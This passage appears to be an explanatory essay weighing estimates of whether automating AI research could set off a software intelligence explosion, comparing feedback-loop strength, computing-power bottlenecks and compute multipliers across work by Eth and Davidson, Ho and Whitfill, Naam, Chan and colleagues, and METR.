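|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 3 times as many papers | 2 papers, 2 months | 6 papers, 3 months | 18 papers, 4.5 months |
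| Each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers | 2 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both rows. In the second, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, so progress accelerates. The arithmetic would give infinitely many doublings within eight months, but real progress would hit some physical limit first. Genewein and colleagues note that growth of this kind in nature usually flattens into an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows when this would happen in AI research.

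From past progress in AI and other software, Eth and Davidson guess that software doubles one to four times each time cumulative research doubles. But researchers had more chips every year during that period, and some of the improvement may have depended on them. With a fixed supply of chips, they lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 doublings. Progress accelerates only if the number is above 1, so their range allows for either outcome.

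Progress could still be fast if the value fell below the threshold. If the value were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, each doubling would take about 35% longer than the one before. Software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year, which Eth and Davidson think is similar to recent progress from software and hardware combined.

### Naam's estimate and the September review

Two pieces from September 2026 differ sharply on this feedback loop. The futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude that early evidence points to a real possibility of such an explosion. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

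The review relies on estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). The paper found that in three areas of AI, each doubling of research effort brought between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings of software. The uncertainty is large, and in two of the three areas the 90% interval extends well below 1.

Chan and colleagues use the central estimates to calculate how fast software would improve if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed progress. The first doubling of software would take 4.5 months, and each later one would take about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times faster than today.

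That calculation leaves out limits on computing power. Ho and Whitfill also consider a case that includes them, with an elasticity of 1 and two-thirds of the weight on computing power. Doubling the thinking then multiplies research output by only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. This cuts all three of their estimates to a third of their previous values, to between about 0.4 and 0.6, which is well below the threshold.

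If we apply the same cut to the review's average figures, each doubling takes about 46% *longer* than the one before. The first three would take 4.5, 6.6 and 9.6 months, so software would double fewer than three times in the 17 months that previously allowed nine. An elasticity below 1 would slow progress further, while a high enough one would largely remove the slowdown. The review calls the evidence on computing power mixed and cites Whitfill and Wu.

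Naam is sceptical partly because OpenAI's data showed that agents needed a lot of help even with short research tasks. He also thinks AI progress has diminishing returns at every step. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* presents a similar argument from Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last.

Some of this evidence has changed since September. OpenAI's agents now complete longer tasks on their own, and METR has found that Anthropic's progress sped up, whereas Naam had seen no sign of acceleration. But Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports an objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models have improved. METR also found that a shortage of computing power is unlikely to stop Anthropic's progress over the next year, but Anthropic keeps buying chips,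 so this finding does not show how much plentiful research thinking could achieve with a fixed supply.

Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is currently too weak to sustain the acceleration, but they see a much smaller shortfall than Naam does. In their calibration, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. To sustain the acceleration, those points would have to make research about twice as productive, a gain of roughly 15% per point. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents arrived, so 4.5 points would raise it by only about half.

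By their figures, the loop needs to be about 1.7 times stronger. They based the 9% on AI engineers' reported productivity gains, which are weak evidence and may well be too high. They also think the effect has been growing. In a note about the work, METR (2026) says the evidence for any single bottleneck is not overwhelming, and a long, rapid acceleration is still possible.

Naam and the review agree that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They disagree about how much stronger it must become, and the estimates are too rough to show who is right. A few better models could be enough if the loop needs 1.7 times more strength, but it might require a new kind of AI if it needs ten times more. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point and doubts only that this would lead to runaway superintelligence, so his estimate is no reason to think that AI can't learn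 to direct research.

### How far could better thinking stretch the chips?

A researcher who chooses better experiments can get the same result with fewer chips, which is what the compute multiplier measures. To include this in the production function, let *m* be the multiplier and replace *K* with *mK*:

R = [a(mK)ʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ]^(1/r)

In the earlier example, ten times as much thinking at an elasticity of 0.5 raised output to 1.8, with a ceiling of 2. If the new researchers also choose experiments twice as well, *m* is 2. Output then rises to 3.3 and the ceiling to 4, even though the company has no more chips than before.

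Eth and Davidson suggest several ways plentiful thinking could help a company get more research out of the same computing power. AI researchers could find bugs before a run starts, watch every experiment, and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could compare each result with everything the company had already tried. They could also concentrate on improvements that need little training, such as better tools for an existing model. More efficient software would reduce the computing power each experiment needs at a given level of ability.

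However, choosing better ideas to test can save only a limited amount of computing power. Suppose one idea in 20 works, and testing an idea takes a chip-week. A researcher who picks ideas at random needs 20 chip-weeks, on average, to find a good one. A researcher whose picks work a quarter of the time needs an average of four, so the multiplier is 5. Even a researcher who never picks a bad idea needs one chip-week to confirm each good one, so the multiplier can't exceed 20.

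To go further, the researcher would have to make the tests smaller, or predict some results so well that no test was necessary. So thinking can keep easing the shortage of chips only if researchers can learn more and more from smaller and smaller experiments. The best models' compute multipliers have risen quickly on TasteVal, but its tasks all fit on one chip. Nobody has published a similar measurement for improvements to full-size models.

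Extra copies of the same system may not raise the multiplier much. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel lets them solve many problems faster but helps much less with harder problems.

Time also limits progress, because a full-size training run can take three months or more. Toby Ord shows in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that progress can't run away towards infinity unless the time for each round of improvement quickly approaches zero. Software gains could shorten the rounds. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of three to cut a two-month run to about three weeks, leaving a factor of ten, instead of 30, for training a more capable model.

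A company would probably also keep buying chips, and AI could help design and make them, though Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* expects those feedback loops to be slower than the software one. In 2025, Davidson estimated a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone would increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year. This measure counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.

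Experiments could narrow this range. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and seeing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

Doubling the amount of thinking may be too small a change to learn much from. With *a* at 0.5, it raises output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46% at an elasticity of 2, and managers would probably struggle to judge that difference. A hundred times as much thinking would multiply output by about 2 at the lower elasticity and about 30 at the higher one. A company couldn't hire that many researchers for a test, but it could give some of its teams 100 times as much agent time as others while holding their experiment compute fixed.
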